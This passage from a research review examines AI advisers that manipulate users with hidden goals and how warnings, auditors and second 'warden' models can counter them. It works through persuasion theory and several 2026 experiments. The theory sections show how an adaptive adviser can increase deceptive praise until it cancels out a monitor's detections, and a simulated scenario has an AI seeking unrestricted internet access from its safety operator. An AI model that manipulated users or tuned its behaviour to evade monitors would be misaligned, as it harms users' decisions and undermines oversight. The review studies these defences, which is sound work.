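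Some participants in the second experiment also learned which answer the chatbot would argue for. This reduced the change by 3.5 points, almost the same as the general warning, though the experiment was too small to rule out a difference of about 3 points between the two. Still, much of the benefit of disclosing a chatbot's purpose may come from reminding people that it could have one. If so, a public body could provide some of that benefit without the bank's cooperation. However, participants read the warning just before the conversation, and a lesson at school or a poster seen months earlier might have much less effect.

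Longer training can let people practise instead of reading. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a roughly 15-minute tutorial in which people play the part of a language model. They predict the next word in a text, then imitate example answers, and finally choose the answer that a reward model would score higher. The tutorial includes examples of manipulation and has participants produce persuasive messages about losing weight. The control group watched a video on the history of AI.

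The 274 participants then met one of three AI agents. One asked for donations to Save the Children, one tried to get money from them by any means, and one recommended hotels while favouring certain options. Participants knew no real money was at stake. The table shows how often the agents succeeded.

| Agent | After the video | After the tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Charity donation | 75.9% | 69.2% |
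| Malicious request for money | 32.4% | 26.2% |
| Hotel recommendation | 60.0% | 44.7% |
| All three | 59.4% | 48.2% |

After adjusting for differences such as education and experience with AI, Fan and colleagues found an odds ratio of 0.58, with a 95% interval from 0.35 to 0.96. The overall reduction is therefore only just distinguishable from chance, and the three individual reductions are not distinguishable from it. The tutorial raised people's ratings of their own AI literacy, but these ratings did not predict who resisted, so it's unclear why the training worked.

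### Resistance or better judgement

A person who ignores all chatbots is safe from manipulation but also loses good advice. Useful training should reduce a dishonest adviser's influence more than an honest one's. The tutorial showed little sign of this. It reduced the malicious agent's success rate by about 6 percentage points and the charity's by about 7. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that it made people more resistant to persuasion in general.

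Fan and colleagues do point to some encouraging signs. Among people who paid, those who had done the tutorial gave more to the charity and less to the malicious agent than the control group did, though the comparison for the malicious agent involves only 11 people in each group. Trained participants also gave the hotel agent higher ratings for truthfulness, which Fan and colleagues treat as a sign of better judgement because they had classed hotel recommendation as ethical persuasion. That interpretation is hard to accept, since their own analysis labelled 23% of this agent's sentences as biased information and 15% as appeals to scarcity. They also measured truthfulness by asking whether people felt they had enough information to decide.

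Orchinik and Rand measured general trust in AI before and after the conversation and found that the warning did not significantly reduce it. The estimate was a fall of 0.8 points out of 100, and the interval excludes a fall of more than about 2.4. This is evidence against a broad loss of trust, but people could still discount what an honest adviser tells them without changing their general opinion of AI. The experiments could not test this because every chatbot in them was instructed to persuade. In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more moved further in whichever direction the AI argued, so lower trust might weaken good persuasion as well as bad.

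Research on older media is more hopeful. Inoculation, also called prebunking, teaches people to resist manipulative tactics by showing them weakened examples. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, in which inoculation helped people tell reliable from unreliable content without making them distrust everything. It also cites five studies in which training made people better at spotting emotional manipulation but no better at telling true from false, unless they were also reminded to think about accuracy. Most of this evidence comes from static material such as news posts. A chatbot can mix useful and manipulative replies in the same conversation, and the user has to respond as it goes along.

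General distrust can do more harm than good when most advisers are honest. Suppose 1,000 customers each talk to an adviser, and 900 of the advisers are honest while 100 are trying to sell Fund C. The honest advisers improve one in five of their customers' choices, and the others worsen one in five. A warning that halves the influence of both prevents 10 bad choices but also 90 good ones. Customers as a group are then worse off unless a bad choice harms a customer more than nine times as much as a good one helps. The truth rule avoided this problem in the conspiracy experiments because it weakened only the false side. A warning could avoid most of it by appearing only when an adviser was steering the customer, but something would have to read the conversation to detect the steering.

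## What a partly informed intermediary can achieve in theory

An intermediary that reads the conversation will catch only some of the bad advice. In a standard model from economics, it can catch half and still prevent none of the harm, because the adviser gives more bad advice to make up for what the intermediary catches.

### Persuading someone who reasons correctly

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked whether a sender can still influence someone who knows the sender's motives and draws the correct conclusion from everything she hears. Their example is a prosecutor who chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but must report the results honestly. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Their numbers also apply to the fund adviser.

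Suppose 30% of the funds that the adviser discusses are good and 70% are bad. The customer knows this, and she invests in a fund if it has at least a 50% chance of being good. The adviser can tell which funds are good but wants her to invest in all of them. If it says nothing, she never invests, because each fund has only a 30% chance of being good. If it praises every fund, its praise doesn't change her estimate, so she still never invests. If it praises only good funds, she invests 30% of the time.

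The adviser can do better by always praising a good fund and praising a bad one with some probability x. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a praised fund is good is then

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x)

This stays at 0.5 or above as long as 0.7x is no more than 0.3, so the adviser can set x as high as 3/7, or about 43%. The customer then invests with probability

0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

Out of 100 funds, the adviser praises all 30 good ones and 30 of the 70 bad ones. The customer knows that half of the praised funds are bad, but investing is still a reasonable choice.

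No other policy gets the customer to invest more often. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that her beliefs after hearing the adviser must average to her starting belief, here 0.3, a condition they call Bayes plausibility. She invests only when she believes the fund has at least a 0.5 chance of being good, so if she invests with probability P, those occasions contribute at least 0.5P to the average. Since the average is 0.3, P can't exceed 0.6.

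The customer gains nothing from this advice. If she ignored it and never invested, she would be right 70% of the time. If she follows it, she buys 30 good funds and avoids 40 bad ones, so she is still right 70% of the time.

The adviser doesn't have to lie. "This fund passed our screening" is true even if the company designed a screening that lets through 43% of bad funds, so a rule against false statements would not prevent this kind of persuasion.

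The result requires commitment, which means the adviser sticks to its policy and the customer knows what the policy is. Without commitment, the adviser would have an incentive to praise each bad fund as it came up, and the customer would expect this and ignore the advice. Human salespeople may find it hard to commit, but an AI adviser with fixed weights and instructions applies roughly the same policy to everyone. The second condition, that customers know the policy, is much less likely to hold.

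A company might be able to leave the task of working out the best policy to a language model. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had language models try to change another model's position on claims from debate collections. Stronger models changed its position more, using strategies that resembled the theory's predictions. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful persuasion, made a small model comparable to large ones. But the receiver was always a language model, and the 45 human participants only judged whether its reactions in 149 transcripts were reasonable, so the experiment can't show that the learned strategies work on people.

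### Adding an auditor

Now suppose an auditor tests the funds. It detects a bad fund with probability d and tells the customer, and it never flags a good one. The adviser knows d and commits to a policy. The customer knows both d and the policy and reasons correctly. The adviser faces no penalty when the auditor catches it. The calculations for this example are illustrations made for this report, and the closest published model is in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* by Min and Ederer (2025).

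A fixed adviser keeps praising 3/7 of the bad funds. Bad funds that it praises therefore make up 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.3 of all funds, and the auditor misses a share 1 − d of them. The customer invests with probability

0.3 + 0.3(1 − d)

An auditor that detects half of the bad funds reduces investment from 60% to 45%.

An adaptive adviser can take advantage of the auditor. Because the auditor removes some bad funds, a praised fund that it has not flagged is more likely to be good than before. The probability is now

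0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x(1 − d))

The adviser can praise more bad funds until this falls back to 0.5, which happens when x(1 − d) = 3/7, or

x = 3 / (7(1 − d))

If the auditor catches half of the bad funds that the adviser praises (d = 0.5), the adviser praises 6/7 of the bad funds, twice as many as without an auditor. The customer still invests 60% of the time.

The adviser runs out of room when x reaches 1, at d = 4/7, or about 57%. Beyond that point it already praises every bad fund, so each further detection costs it a sale. The customer invests with probability

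0.3 + 0.7(1 − d)

| Bad funds the auditor detects | Bad funds an adaptive adviser praises | Customer invests, fixed adviser | Customer invests, adaptive adviser | Customer decides correctly, adaptive adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 43% | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| 25% | 57% | 52.5% | 60% | 70% |
| 50% | 86% | 45% | 60% | 70% |
| 57% | 100% | 43% | 60% | 70% |
| 80% | 100% | 36% | 44% | 86% |
| 100% | 100% | 30% | 30% | 100% |

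An auditor could look successful here without helping anyone. At a detection rate of 50%, it catches 30 bad recommendations for every 100 funds, but the customer still buys 30 bad funds, as many as she would have bought without the auditor.

The detection rate at which the auditor starts to help depends on how hard the customer is to persuade. If p is the share of good funds and t is the probability she requires before investing, the rate is

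1 − p(1 − t) / (t(1 − p))

With t at 0.5, the auditor has to detect 89% of bad funds to help the customer if only 10% of funds are good, but 18% if 45% are good. If 60% of funds are good, the customer invests without any advice, so the adviser doesn't have to persuade them and the auditor helps even if it detects only a few bad funds. Many people who open a banking app have probably already decided to buy something, so the auditor may be more useful to them than the table suggests.

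Penalties could matter more than the auditor's accuracy. Suppose the company earns one fee per sale and pays a fine each time the auditor exposes a bad fund that it recommended. If the auditor detects a bad fund with probability d, recommending one brings in a fee with probability 1 − d and a fine with probability d, so the company loses money on average once the fine exceeds (1 − d)/d fees. If the auditor detects only 25% of bad funds, a fine larger than three fees is enough. The adviser then recommends only good funds, whereas the same auditor achieves nothing without fines.

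If an auditor raises false alarms, a fall in sales doesn't necessarily mean that customers are making better decisions. Suppose the auditor detects half of the bad funds but also flags one good fund in ten. The adviser's best policy is then to praise 77% of the bad funds. The customer invests 54% of the time instead of 60%, but she still decides correctly 70% of the time because, for every 100 funds, she avoids three more bad ones but misses three good ones.

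### Published models of lie detection

Min and Ederer's detector flags false statements rather than bad funds. With the numbers from the fund example, its threshold is also 4/7, and below that the sender again lies just enough to cancel out the detector's effect.

Above the threshold, the adviser in Min and Ederer's model sometimes calls a good fund bad. The customer invests anyway. If the detector flags the statement as a lie, she knows the fund is good, and if it doesn't, the fund is still likely enough to be good that she takes the risk. At a detection rate of 80%, their formulas imply that the adviser calls 56% of good funds bad and makes a sale 46.7% of the time, compared with 44% against the auditor that tests funds. A real customer who heard that a fund was bad would probably not buy it, so this part of the theory is a poor guide to practice.

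Their result is more worrying for choices with more than two possible states, because the detector then has no effect on either side's payoff, however accurate it is. Exposing a lie is less informative here, since a customer who learns that "Fund A is the best of the three" is false still doesn't know whether to buy B or C. An auditor that checks the funds themselves could tell her which one to buy.

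The ranking can reverse when the adviser does not commit to a known policy. In *Cheap Talk and Lie Detection* (2022), the receiver decides whether to pay to inspect a claim, and detecting lies helps her more than verifying the facts because it gives more advisers a reason to be truthful. Which kind of auditor is better therefore depends partly on whether the adviser follows a known policy or says whatever suits it in each conversation.

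Min and Ederer also consider a sender whose commitment holds only some of the time, and find that a better detector can then make the receiver worse off. Suppose the adviser is bound by its announced policy in one conversation out of three. When detection is weak, the customer doesn't believe its praise, so she invests only when the detector proves that a fund is good. Her share of correct decisions rises from 70% to about 81% as the detection rate approaches 36%. At that point the detector catches enough lies to make the remaining praise believable again, the adviser exploits this, and her share of correct decisions falls back to 70%.

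A similar effect appears in *Strategic Disinformation Generation and Detection*, which models a detector that also makes false accusations. Making the detector more accurate increases lying when it catches few lies and reduces lying when it catches many.

Samad and Rentschler, in *Bayesian Persuasion with Fact-Checking*, tested whether people respond to detection as the theory predicts. They assigned 240 students to groups in which false messages had a 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% chance of being flagged. In each round, a sender saw a ball drawn from an urn with one red and two blue balls. The sender earned $2 if the receiver guessed red, and the receiver earned $2 for a correct guess. In theory, detection should not have helped until it passed 50%, because senders would lie more to compensate. But senders didn't lie noticeably more at any detection rate, so fact-checking helped.

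Samad and Rentschler suggest that the senders disliked lying, were less sophisticated than the theory assumes, or didn't expect receivers to reason correctly. This is encouraging for auditors of human salespeople but less so for auditors of AI advisers, since training on thousands of sales could lead an AI adviser to lie more without anyone at the company deciding that it should.

### When the adviser does not know what the user can check

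How often the adviser can praise bad funds depends on how accurate the auditor is. Suppose the adviser knows only that the auditor detects between 25% and 50% of bad funds, while the customer knows the exact rate. If the adviser praises as many bad funds as a 50% rate would allow, but the true rate is 25%, a praised fund that passes the audit has only a 40% chance of being good, and the customer stops investing. To guard against this, the adviser must assume 25% and praise 57% of bad funds. If the true rate is 50%, the customer then invests 50% of the time and decides correctly 80% of the time, compared with 70% when the adviser knows the rate.

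An auditor therefore has a reason to tell customers how accurate it is without telling the adviser, though this would be hard to arrange. *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion* (2026) models a sender who fears fact-checking and considers a range of possible rates of it. It shows that an observer who sees only how the sender ranks different ways of disclosing information can't tell whether the sender fears fact-checking.

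The adviser may also learn what the user can check. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (Vurankaya and Topcu, 2026) models a user who has an outside source, such as a review site, that the adviser can't see. In every round the adviser chooses what to reveal and then observes only whether the user buys. It gradually works out what the source tells the user by varying the strength of its evidence and noting at what strength the user's behaviour changes.

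Vurankaya and Topcu measure the sender's regret, the total payoff it loses compared with a sender who understood the source from the start. Over T rounds, their algorithm keeps regret to roughly the order of T^(3/4), so the bound on the average loss per round shrinks like T^(−1/4), and sixteen times as many rounds would halve it. A popular adviser could have that many conversations, but the result assumes that the outside source never changes, which would not hold for an auditor that regularly changes its tests. It also assumes that the sender knows the receiver's preferences and starting beliefs. The bound doesn't cover computing time, and calculating the final policy takes exponential time.

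### Intermediaries that depend on the adviser for information

A warning model that is given only the transcript has no evidence of its own about the funds. The closest theory is in *Bayesian Persuasion with Mediators* by Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy (2022), where information passes through a chain of mediators before reaching the receiver. Each mediator can pass on, blur or withhold what it receives, but can't add information. Each mediator and the receiver know the policies of those earlier in the chain.

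In this model, a single mediator never benefits the adviser, but it doesn't necessarily help the customer either. A mediator whose goals exactly match the customer's passes on everything the adviser says, because blurring the adviser's praise could only make her decisions worse. The adviser still sells 60% of the time, and the customer still decides correctly 70% of the time.

A stricter mediator can do much better. If it regards a bad purchase as three times as harmful as a good purchase is beneficial, it would rather withhold praise that is right only half the time. The adviser can get praise past it only if that praise is right at least 75% of the time, which means praising no more than 1/7 of bad funds:

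0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 1/7) = 0.75

The customer now invests 40% of the time and decides correctly 90% of the time. The mediator knows only what the adviser tells it, but its threat to withhold weak recommendations forces the adviser to be more selective. This works only if the adviser responds to the threat. If the adviser kept praising 43% of bad funds, the mediator would block every recommendation and the customer would again decide correctly only 70% of the time. The mediator also needs the power to withhold messages, which the warden that Wachowiak and colleagues tested did not have.

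Arieli and colleagues found that adding a second mediator can raise the sender's payoff. The first mediator may want to blur some information, but it passes the information on intact because the second might otherwise blur it further, in a way the first dislikes. A company that adds a second review stage could therefore weaken the first one without changing its rules.

In *The Bounds of Mediated Communication*, Corrao and Dai (2026) study a mediator that works for the sender and can commit to rules, but can't verify what the sender reports. They prove that this mediator can achieve as much for the sender as Bayesian persuasion only when the sender could have achieved the same by talking to the receiver directly, without commitment. In the fund example, the adviser would report every fund as good, so the mediator's rating would give the customer no information.

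An unverified report can still be useful when raising one buyer's interest lowers another's. Corrao and Dai give the example of a platform that lists a product suited either to two buyers of one kind or to a single buyer of another. If the product has a 20% chance of suiting the single buyer, their conditions imply average sales of 2 when the seller talks to buyers directly, about 2.33 through the platform, and 2.6 if the platform can verify the facts. The platform sometimes sends messages that reduce sales, which makes it worthwhile for the seller to report honestly. A mediator can't do this with an adviser that always benefits from sounding more positive.

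### Who pays the intermediary, and who hears it

An auditor that can investigate for itself may still lack a reason to do so. In *Moral Hazard in Delegated Bayesian Persuasion*, Youmbi Fotso, Chen and Zhu (2026) analyse an intermediary whose investigation is costly and hidden from the principal that pays for it. They mention AI auditors as one application. The principal can base the payment only on what the receiver does. In this model the principal wants to influence the receiver, not protect her.

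A flat fee is enough if the intermediary already ranks outcomes as the principal does. But an auditor who doesn't care about the outcome has no reason to investigate for a flat fee, because the work takes effort and nobody can observe it. If the company instead pays the auditor a bonus whenever a customer invests, the auditor has the same incentives as the adviser. If the auditor could choose any test and testing took almost no effort, it would choose one that passes every good fund and 3/7 of the bad ones. It would report the results honestly, and customers would still invest 60% of the time.

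An intermediary can also reduce how much useful information the adviser gives. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) describes a headquarters that commissions a public study of demand and then asks a regional manager about local conditions. The manager wants a larger division, especially when demand is strong. Good news about demand therefore makes her less credible on local conditions, even though the study contains no information about them.

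In their model, local conditions range from 0 to 1, and the conflict is the gap between the actions that the two sides prefer. With a conflict of 0.05, the manager can credibly distinguish three levels of local conditions. With 0.1 she can distinguish two, and above 0.25 she can't credibly say anything. In Jain and Roy's main example, a fully informative study would allow five levels after news of weak demand and none after news of strong demand. A deliberately vaguer study works better, allowing four levels after one report and two after the other.

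The same could happen in the banking app if a public notice revealed that an unusually large commission was on offer this month, because the adviser's accurate advice would become less credible too. When headquarters keeps the detailed data and publishes only a summary, it avoids losing the forecasting accuracy that a vaguer study would sacrifice. This supports using private warnings, which can inform the user without changing what the adviser knows.

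### Guarantees for the user

A user who reasons correctly and knows the adviser's policy can always ignore the advice, so on average it can't leave her worse off than relying on her prior knowledge alone. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) study how much one misaligned AI adviser could help her. In their model, she answers n yes-or-no questions and wants to get as many right as possible, while the AI wants her to answer "yes" as often as possible.

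If she would get R correct answers on average without advice, then even the most helpful of the AI's optimal policies leaves her with at most

(n + R) / 2

If she would get seven of ten questions right alone, the limit is 8.5. She can always expect to get at least half right alone, so the AI can't raise her score by more than 50%. This limit caps the benefit but doesn't ensure any improvement, despite the word "guarantees" in the title. When the answers are independent of each other, she gains nothing. The fund example has only one question, so its result of 70% with or without advice is consistent with the paper's result.

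The user can do better when questions are related, because the AI has more difficulty steering one answer without revealing something about another. Yachbes and Tardos construct a case with six related questions in which the AI's optimal policy raises the user's score by about 26%. They also describe earlier work by Collina and colleagues in which competition between several AI systems with different aims can help the user more.

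### Users who do not update correctly

The guarantee that a user can't lose on average no longer holds if she misinterprets the evidence. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Kobayashi, 2026) revisits the judge and prosecutor example with a receiver who neglects base rates, that is, who gives too little weight to how common guilt, or a good fund, was to begin with.

A correct reasoner multiplies the prior odds that a fund is good, 3 to 7, by the strength of the evidence. One version of base-rate neglect uses the square root of the prior odds instead, which raises them from 0.43 to 0.65. The adviser can then praise 65% of bad funds and still persuade the customer to invest. She invests 76% of the time and decides correctly only 54% of the time, so she would do better to ignore the adviser.

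Kobayashi proves that an adviser can exploit this kind of user even more by communicating in two steps. The first message can be empty. When the user processes it, she again discounts her prior belief and moves towards even odds. The adviser can then praise 81% of bad funds, so she invests 87% of the time and decides correctly only 43% of the time. The number of steps makes no difference for someone who reasons correctly. The result could matter for chatbots, which persuade over many turns, though real people may not become more optimistic each time a chatbot says nothing useful.

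Some reasoning mistakes protect the user. If she moves only halfway from her starting belief to the one the evidence supports, the adviser has to provide stronger evidence, just as it does when the strict mediator threatens to withhold weak recommendations. If the adviser sends a single message, its praise must be right 70% of the time to persuade her. She then invests 43% of the time and decides correctly 87% of the time, which is better than a perfect reasoner does.

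The auditor's value also depends on how the customer reasons. A credulous customer believes all praise, so the adviser already praises every bad fund and cannot make up for detection by praising more of them. The customer would have bought every bad fund that the auditor catches. For a customer who neglects base rates and hears a single message, the auditor begins to help at a detection rate of 35%, compared with 57% for a perfect reasoner. An auditor that seems useless in the standard model could therefore help people who trust the adviser too much, as many participants in the conspiracy experiments seemed to.

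Much also depends on what the customer infers when the auditor stays silent. The adaptive adviser succeeds because a customer who reasons correctly treats silence as a modest sign that the fund is good. If she listens to warnings but infers nothing from silence, the adviser can't praise more bad funds without losing her trust, and even a weak auditor helps her. She does much worse if she overestimates the auditor. If she thinks it detects 90% of bad funds when it detects only 25%, the adviser can praise every fund, and she will buy whatever the auditor doesn't flag. She then decides correctly only 47.5% of the time, compared with 70% without an auditor.

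## A second model that warns the user during the conversation

Unlike a general warning about chatbots, a second model could warn the user only when an adviser is steering them. Three teams tested versions of this idea in 2026, with 758 participants in total, and all found that live warnings reduced steering. Only one also measured how the warnings affected people who were getting honest advice.

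### One exchange, step by step

In Wachowiak and colleagues' system, the persuader writes a message, the warden either sends the user a private note or stays silent, and then the user replies. The warden reads the whole conversation so far, but not the persuader's private reasoning.

The warden is an off-the-shelf language model with less than a page of instructions. It should step in when it finds clear tactics such as false urgency or guilt, claims that don't make sense, growing pressure after the user has resisted, or signs that the user is giving in for no good reason. It should stay silent if the request looks routine, the user is coping well, or the risk is only speculative. Each note gives a risk level, medium or high, and a two- or three-sentence warning with one concrete action the user can take.

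Suppose the fund adviser tells the bank customer that the offer on Fund C closes tonight. The warden might tell her that the deadline is a pressure tactic and suggest asking for the charges and ten-year returns of all three funds. She can ignore the suggestion. If she follows it, the adviser sees her question but not the warden's message.

### Steering with and without a warden

Each of the 120 participants had four conversations with an AI, each lasting 9 to 11 turns and leading to a decision. They chose among three simulated funds, picked one of two job candidates, decided between a bold and a safe strategy for a board meeting, and set up a website with a coding assistant that asked for access to their files. The AI was honest in two of these conversations and had a hidden goal in the other two, such as selling the fund with the high broker fee or getting access to the whole home directory.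 Some participants had a warden in every conversation and the others never had one. The persuader was Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was the older and weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The AIs with hidden goals got the decision they wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one.

| Decision | Reduction in the persuader's success, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Choosing a fund | 45 |
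| Granting file access | 39 |
| Choosing a board strategy | 38 |
| Hiring a candidate | 19 (not distinguishable from chance) |

The 35-point difference is more informative than the 65.4%, which includes people who would have chosen badly without any persuasion.

It's less clear what caused the difference. People who have a warden know that a system is looking for manipulation, and that knowledge alone could make them more careful. Wachowiak and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the warden's presence from the effect of its alerts or advice. A comparison group that received only a general reminder would have helped, because a short written warning can reduce persuasion by itself.

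In one of the two manipulative conversations, the team also gave the persuader a personality profile of the participant. This made no reliable difference to its success. The estimates ranged from 19 points lower in hiring to 20 points higher in the board pitch, so the study was too small to rule out a useful effect.

### Honest advice that looks like steering

An honest assistant counted as successful if the user made the right decision, such as choosing the fund with the best expected return. The warden reduced honest assistants' success rate by 8.6 percentage points on average.

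The losses were largest in hiring and investment. In hiring, the warden too often mistook an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for an attempt to steer the user. In investment, it sometimes warned that an honest broker's focus on expected returns might be a trick, which encouraged users who already wanted to avoid the worst case.

Two of the warden's notes show why this happens. The best fund in the experiment was called Anchor. When a dishonest broker kept pushing a fund called Harbor, the participant had already calculated that Anchor had the higher expected value, so the warden could rely on her arithmetic and told her to stick to it. When an honest broker recommended Anchor to someone else, the warden warned that the broker was "consistently emphasizing Anchor" and asking leading questions. It seems to have had little evidence except the broker's persistence,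 and an honest adviser with a clear favourite will be persistent too. Giving the warden the fact sheets and telling it to check them might prevent many of these mistakes, though the experiment didn't test that.

Users were not always worse off when the warden kept an assistant from succeeding. When the warden objected to a justified request for folder access, people usually offered something narrower, such as uploading the one file the assistant needed. In the board pitch, honest assistants did better with a warden than without one.

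### Can a weak model watch a strong one?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. It matters for warning models because the persuader may be the best model a company can buy, while the model protecting the user may be cheaper and less capable.

Wachowiak and colleagues ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which an AI model also played the user. The 14 scenarios included a sales representative selling a charity a subscription it didn't need and an AI system asking its safety operator for unrestricted internet access. In the main simulations, they used three models of different strength from each of seven model families. The strongest played the persuader and the weakest played the user, while the warden could be any of the three.

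| Warden | How often the persuader succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| Weak (the same model as the user) | 13.5% |
| Middle | 12.8% |
| Strong (the same model as the persuader) | 10.8% |

The strong warden was reliably better than the weak one, but the weak one achieved almost 90% of the same reduction (21.2 of 23.9 points). The weak warden was the same model as the user and read the same conversation, so its benefit came from its instructions rather than from greater ability. It was instructed to look for manipulation, while the user was instructed to complete a task.

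Giving the user model a sceptical prompt instead of a warden worked about as well as some wardens, but several others did better. The prompt told the user model to watch for urgency, guilt, flattery and claims of authority, and to ask for verification or decline if it found them. Persuaders succeeded 23 percentage points less often when the warden's notes explained the problem than when the warden could only send a fixed notice of risk.

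In these comparisons, AI models played the users, and they are a poor stand-in for people. They followed the warden's advice against a persuader far more closely than the human participants did, and no single model predicted human decisions well. The human experiment tested only one pairing of persuader and warden. It shows that a somewhat weaker warden can help, but not how much weaker the warden could be before it stops helping.

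The persuaders' instructions also never mentioned a warden, so nothing prompted them to look for tactics that a weak warden would miss. In theory, a persuader that adapts can eliminate the benefit of a moderately accurate detector. A warden from the same model family as the persuader might also make the same errors.

Small wardens still have a practical advantage, because they can run on the user's own computer. Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with about 4 billion weights, is small enough to do this, and it was one of the two wardens that best combined protection with few losses for honest assistants. A warden has to read every message, and *AI Watchdog* cites a survey in which 82% of people considered their chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, so many users would presumably prefer not to send them to another company.

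### When and how to interrupt

A warning can appear before or during the conversation, and it can take more or less of the user's attention. *AI Watchdog* compared four designs, each presented by an animated dog beside the chat. The 150 participants used GPT-4o to plan a trip to Paris and then to prepare a work presentation. At ten fixed points, the researchers used a script to instruct the model to try one of five tactics: flattery, favouring a brand, claiming human experiences, slipping in a topic the user hadn't raised, or encouraging something harmful.

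In the two live designs, the dog barked when a second model detected one of these tactics. The warning named the tactic and included a question about the message, but gave no verdict. The table shows how often participants followed the suggestions that came with a tactic.

| Design | Steered suggestions followed |
|---|---|
| No protection | 71.7% |
| Briefing on the five tactics beforehand | 60.0% |
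| Briefing, plus writing a manipulative message oneself | 59.3% |
| Live warning that the user could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Live warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissible live warning differed reliably from no protection. With 30 people in each group, its 18-point reduction has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points either way. None of the four designs differed reliably from any other, so the experiment doesn't show that live warnings work better than briefings, or that asking for a reply does harm. The results are some evidence against the researchers' prediction that the live warning with a written reply would work best.

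The clearest result came from a choice between two real hotels in Paris. GPT-4o warmly described the one with lower ratings and a higher price. Half of the participants who got no warning chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those who got the dismissible warning.

Most of the other choices are harder to judge. For the flattery tactic, GPT-4o complimented the user's taste and then made one suggestion. That suggestion might have been good, but turning it down still counted as resistance. Everyone in the experiment talked to a manipulative chatbot, and the measure covers only the steered suggestions, so we can't tell whether the barking dog also made people reject good ideas.

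People could resist the manipulation without spotting it themselves. They could flag any suspicious message with a click, but 80% never flagged any of the scripted ones, and the live warnings did not increase flagging. Warned participants may have seen no point in flagging a message they had just been warned about, but they also didn't report noticing more manipulation afterwards.

Repeating the warnings may also help. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) tested warnings during simulated scam calls. One group received a single alert when the call turned to financial information, and another received predictions of what the caller would say at each stage of the scam. The single alert did no better than no alert, while the predictions kept participants cautious for longer. All participants knew in advance that a call might be fraudulent, so a single alert gave them less new information than it would have in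 an unexpected call.

### Warnings that name the hidden goal

Smith and colleagues tested warnings that also include the persuader's goal, which a warden with only the transcript would have to infer. Their persuader, which ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had to choose at most one manipulative tactic and one hidden incentive before writing each reply. Their interface, DISARM, turned these choices into labels.

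Participants sought advice on a topic they had chosen, such as managing money or whether to trust companies with their data. After the persuader's third reply, those with DISARM saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, followed by a short tutorial. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply labelled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on the reply highlighted the relevant words and showed an explanation of the tactic and the incentive behind it. This layered design was based on interviews with 12 early users, who largely ignored a more detailed panel beside the chat.

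The 250 participants without DISARM moved 15.3 points towards the persuader's position on a 100-point scale. The 238 with DISARM moved 3.3 points, 78% less. Adjusted for topic, the difference was 12.1 points (95% interval 7.9 to 16.3).

The difference in points is more informative than the percentage. The software offered participants the topics they had rated lowest for belief and confidence, so regression to the mean probably raised their second ratings a little. If it added 2 points in each group, DISARM removed 12 of 13.3 points of real persuasion, or 90%. No group had a neutral conversation, so the true percentage is unknown.

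DISARM may have looked more effective than it would be against a real salesman, because the persuader had instructions to back off whenever the participant resisted. If the labels encouraged someone to object, the persuader eased the pressure, and a company selling Fund C would have no reason to want that.

The experiment also can't show which part of the interface caused the effect, because everyone with DISARM saw the general notice, the tags and the named incentives together. In another experiment, disclosing a chatbot's purpose and instructions halved persuasion without any live labels, so naming the incentive could account for much of DISARM's effect.

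At the end, all participants learned what the persuader had been trying to do. Those who had not seen labels during the conversation still rated the persuader's advice as more accurate than the others did (3.9 against 3.2 on a seven-point scale) and were more inclined to act on it (3.6 against 2.8). This is a good reason to warn people during the conversation instead of correcting them afterwards.

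DISARM also lowered people's opinion of AI systems other than the one they had just used. Among people with DISARM, agreement that AI assistants generally have their users' best interests in mind fell by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.06 among people without it. The groups did not differ reliably on three similar questions, such as whether AI assistants give competent advice. Losing some trust could be healthy, but it could also make people discount an honest assistant later.

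### How people pushed back

DISARM's warnings never included instructions on how to respond, so the transcripts show how people respond to a warning without them. Smith and colleagues sorted the 1,927 messages from participants who had DISARM into 16 strategies in five groups. A message could belong to more than one group.

| Response | Share of messages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No resistance | 40.5% | Thanking the chatbot and moving on |
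| Disputing the content | 28.4% | Asking for sources, or giving a counterexample |
| Changing how the chatbot answers | 24.0% | Asking for other options or specific products |
| Expressing a feeling | 7.0% | Disbelief, unease or an insult |
| Confronting its motives | 4.6% | Asking whether it is being manipulative |

The table understates how much people resisted once they had the labels, because the share without resistance includes messages they wrote before the notice appeared. Each person wrote about eight messages, and up to three of those came before the notice.

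Participants who resisted less tended to move further towards the persuader's position (a correlation of 0.28). Asking about the persuader's motives had no clear relationship with which way people moved. People who were already hard to persuade may also have been the ones who argued, so these results don't show that users should argue about facts and leave motives alone. An experiment could settle this by giving suggested replies, such as a request for the case against Fund C, to randomly chosen users.

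Every participant had to send at least seven messages, so the study could not measure the simplest defence, which is to stop talking to the chatbot. Smith and colleagues worry that a protective interface could even discourage people from leaving a manipulative conversation by making it seem safe.

### How much the transcript gives away

The three warning systems worked with very different information.

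| Study | What the warning system had | Was the persuader told about it? | Effect of the warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachowiak and colleagues | The transcript | No | Persuader's success fell from 65.4% to 30.4% |
| *AI Watchdog*, dismissible warning | The latest exchange and definitions of the five scripted tactics | No, and its tactics came at fixed points | Steered choices fell from 71.7% to 53.7% |
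| Smith and colleagues | The persuader's chosen tactic and hidden incentive | No, but it had to back off if the user resisted | Belief shift fell from 15.3 to 3.3 points |

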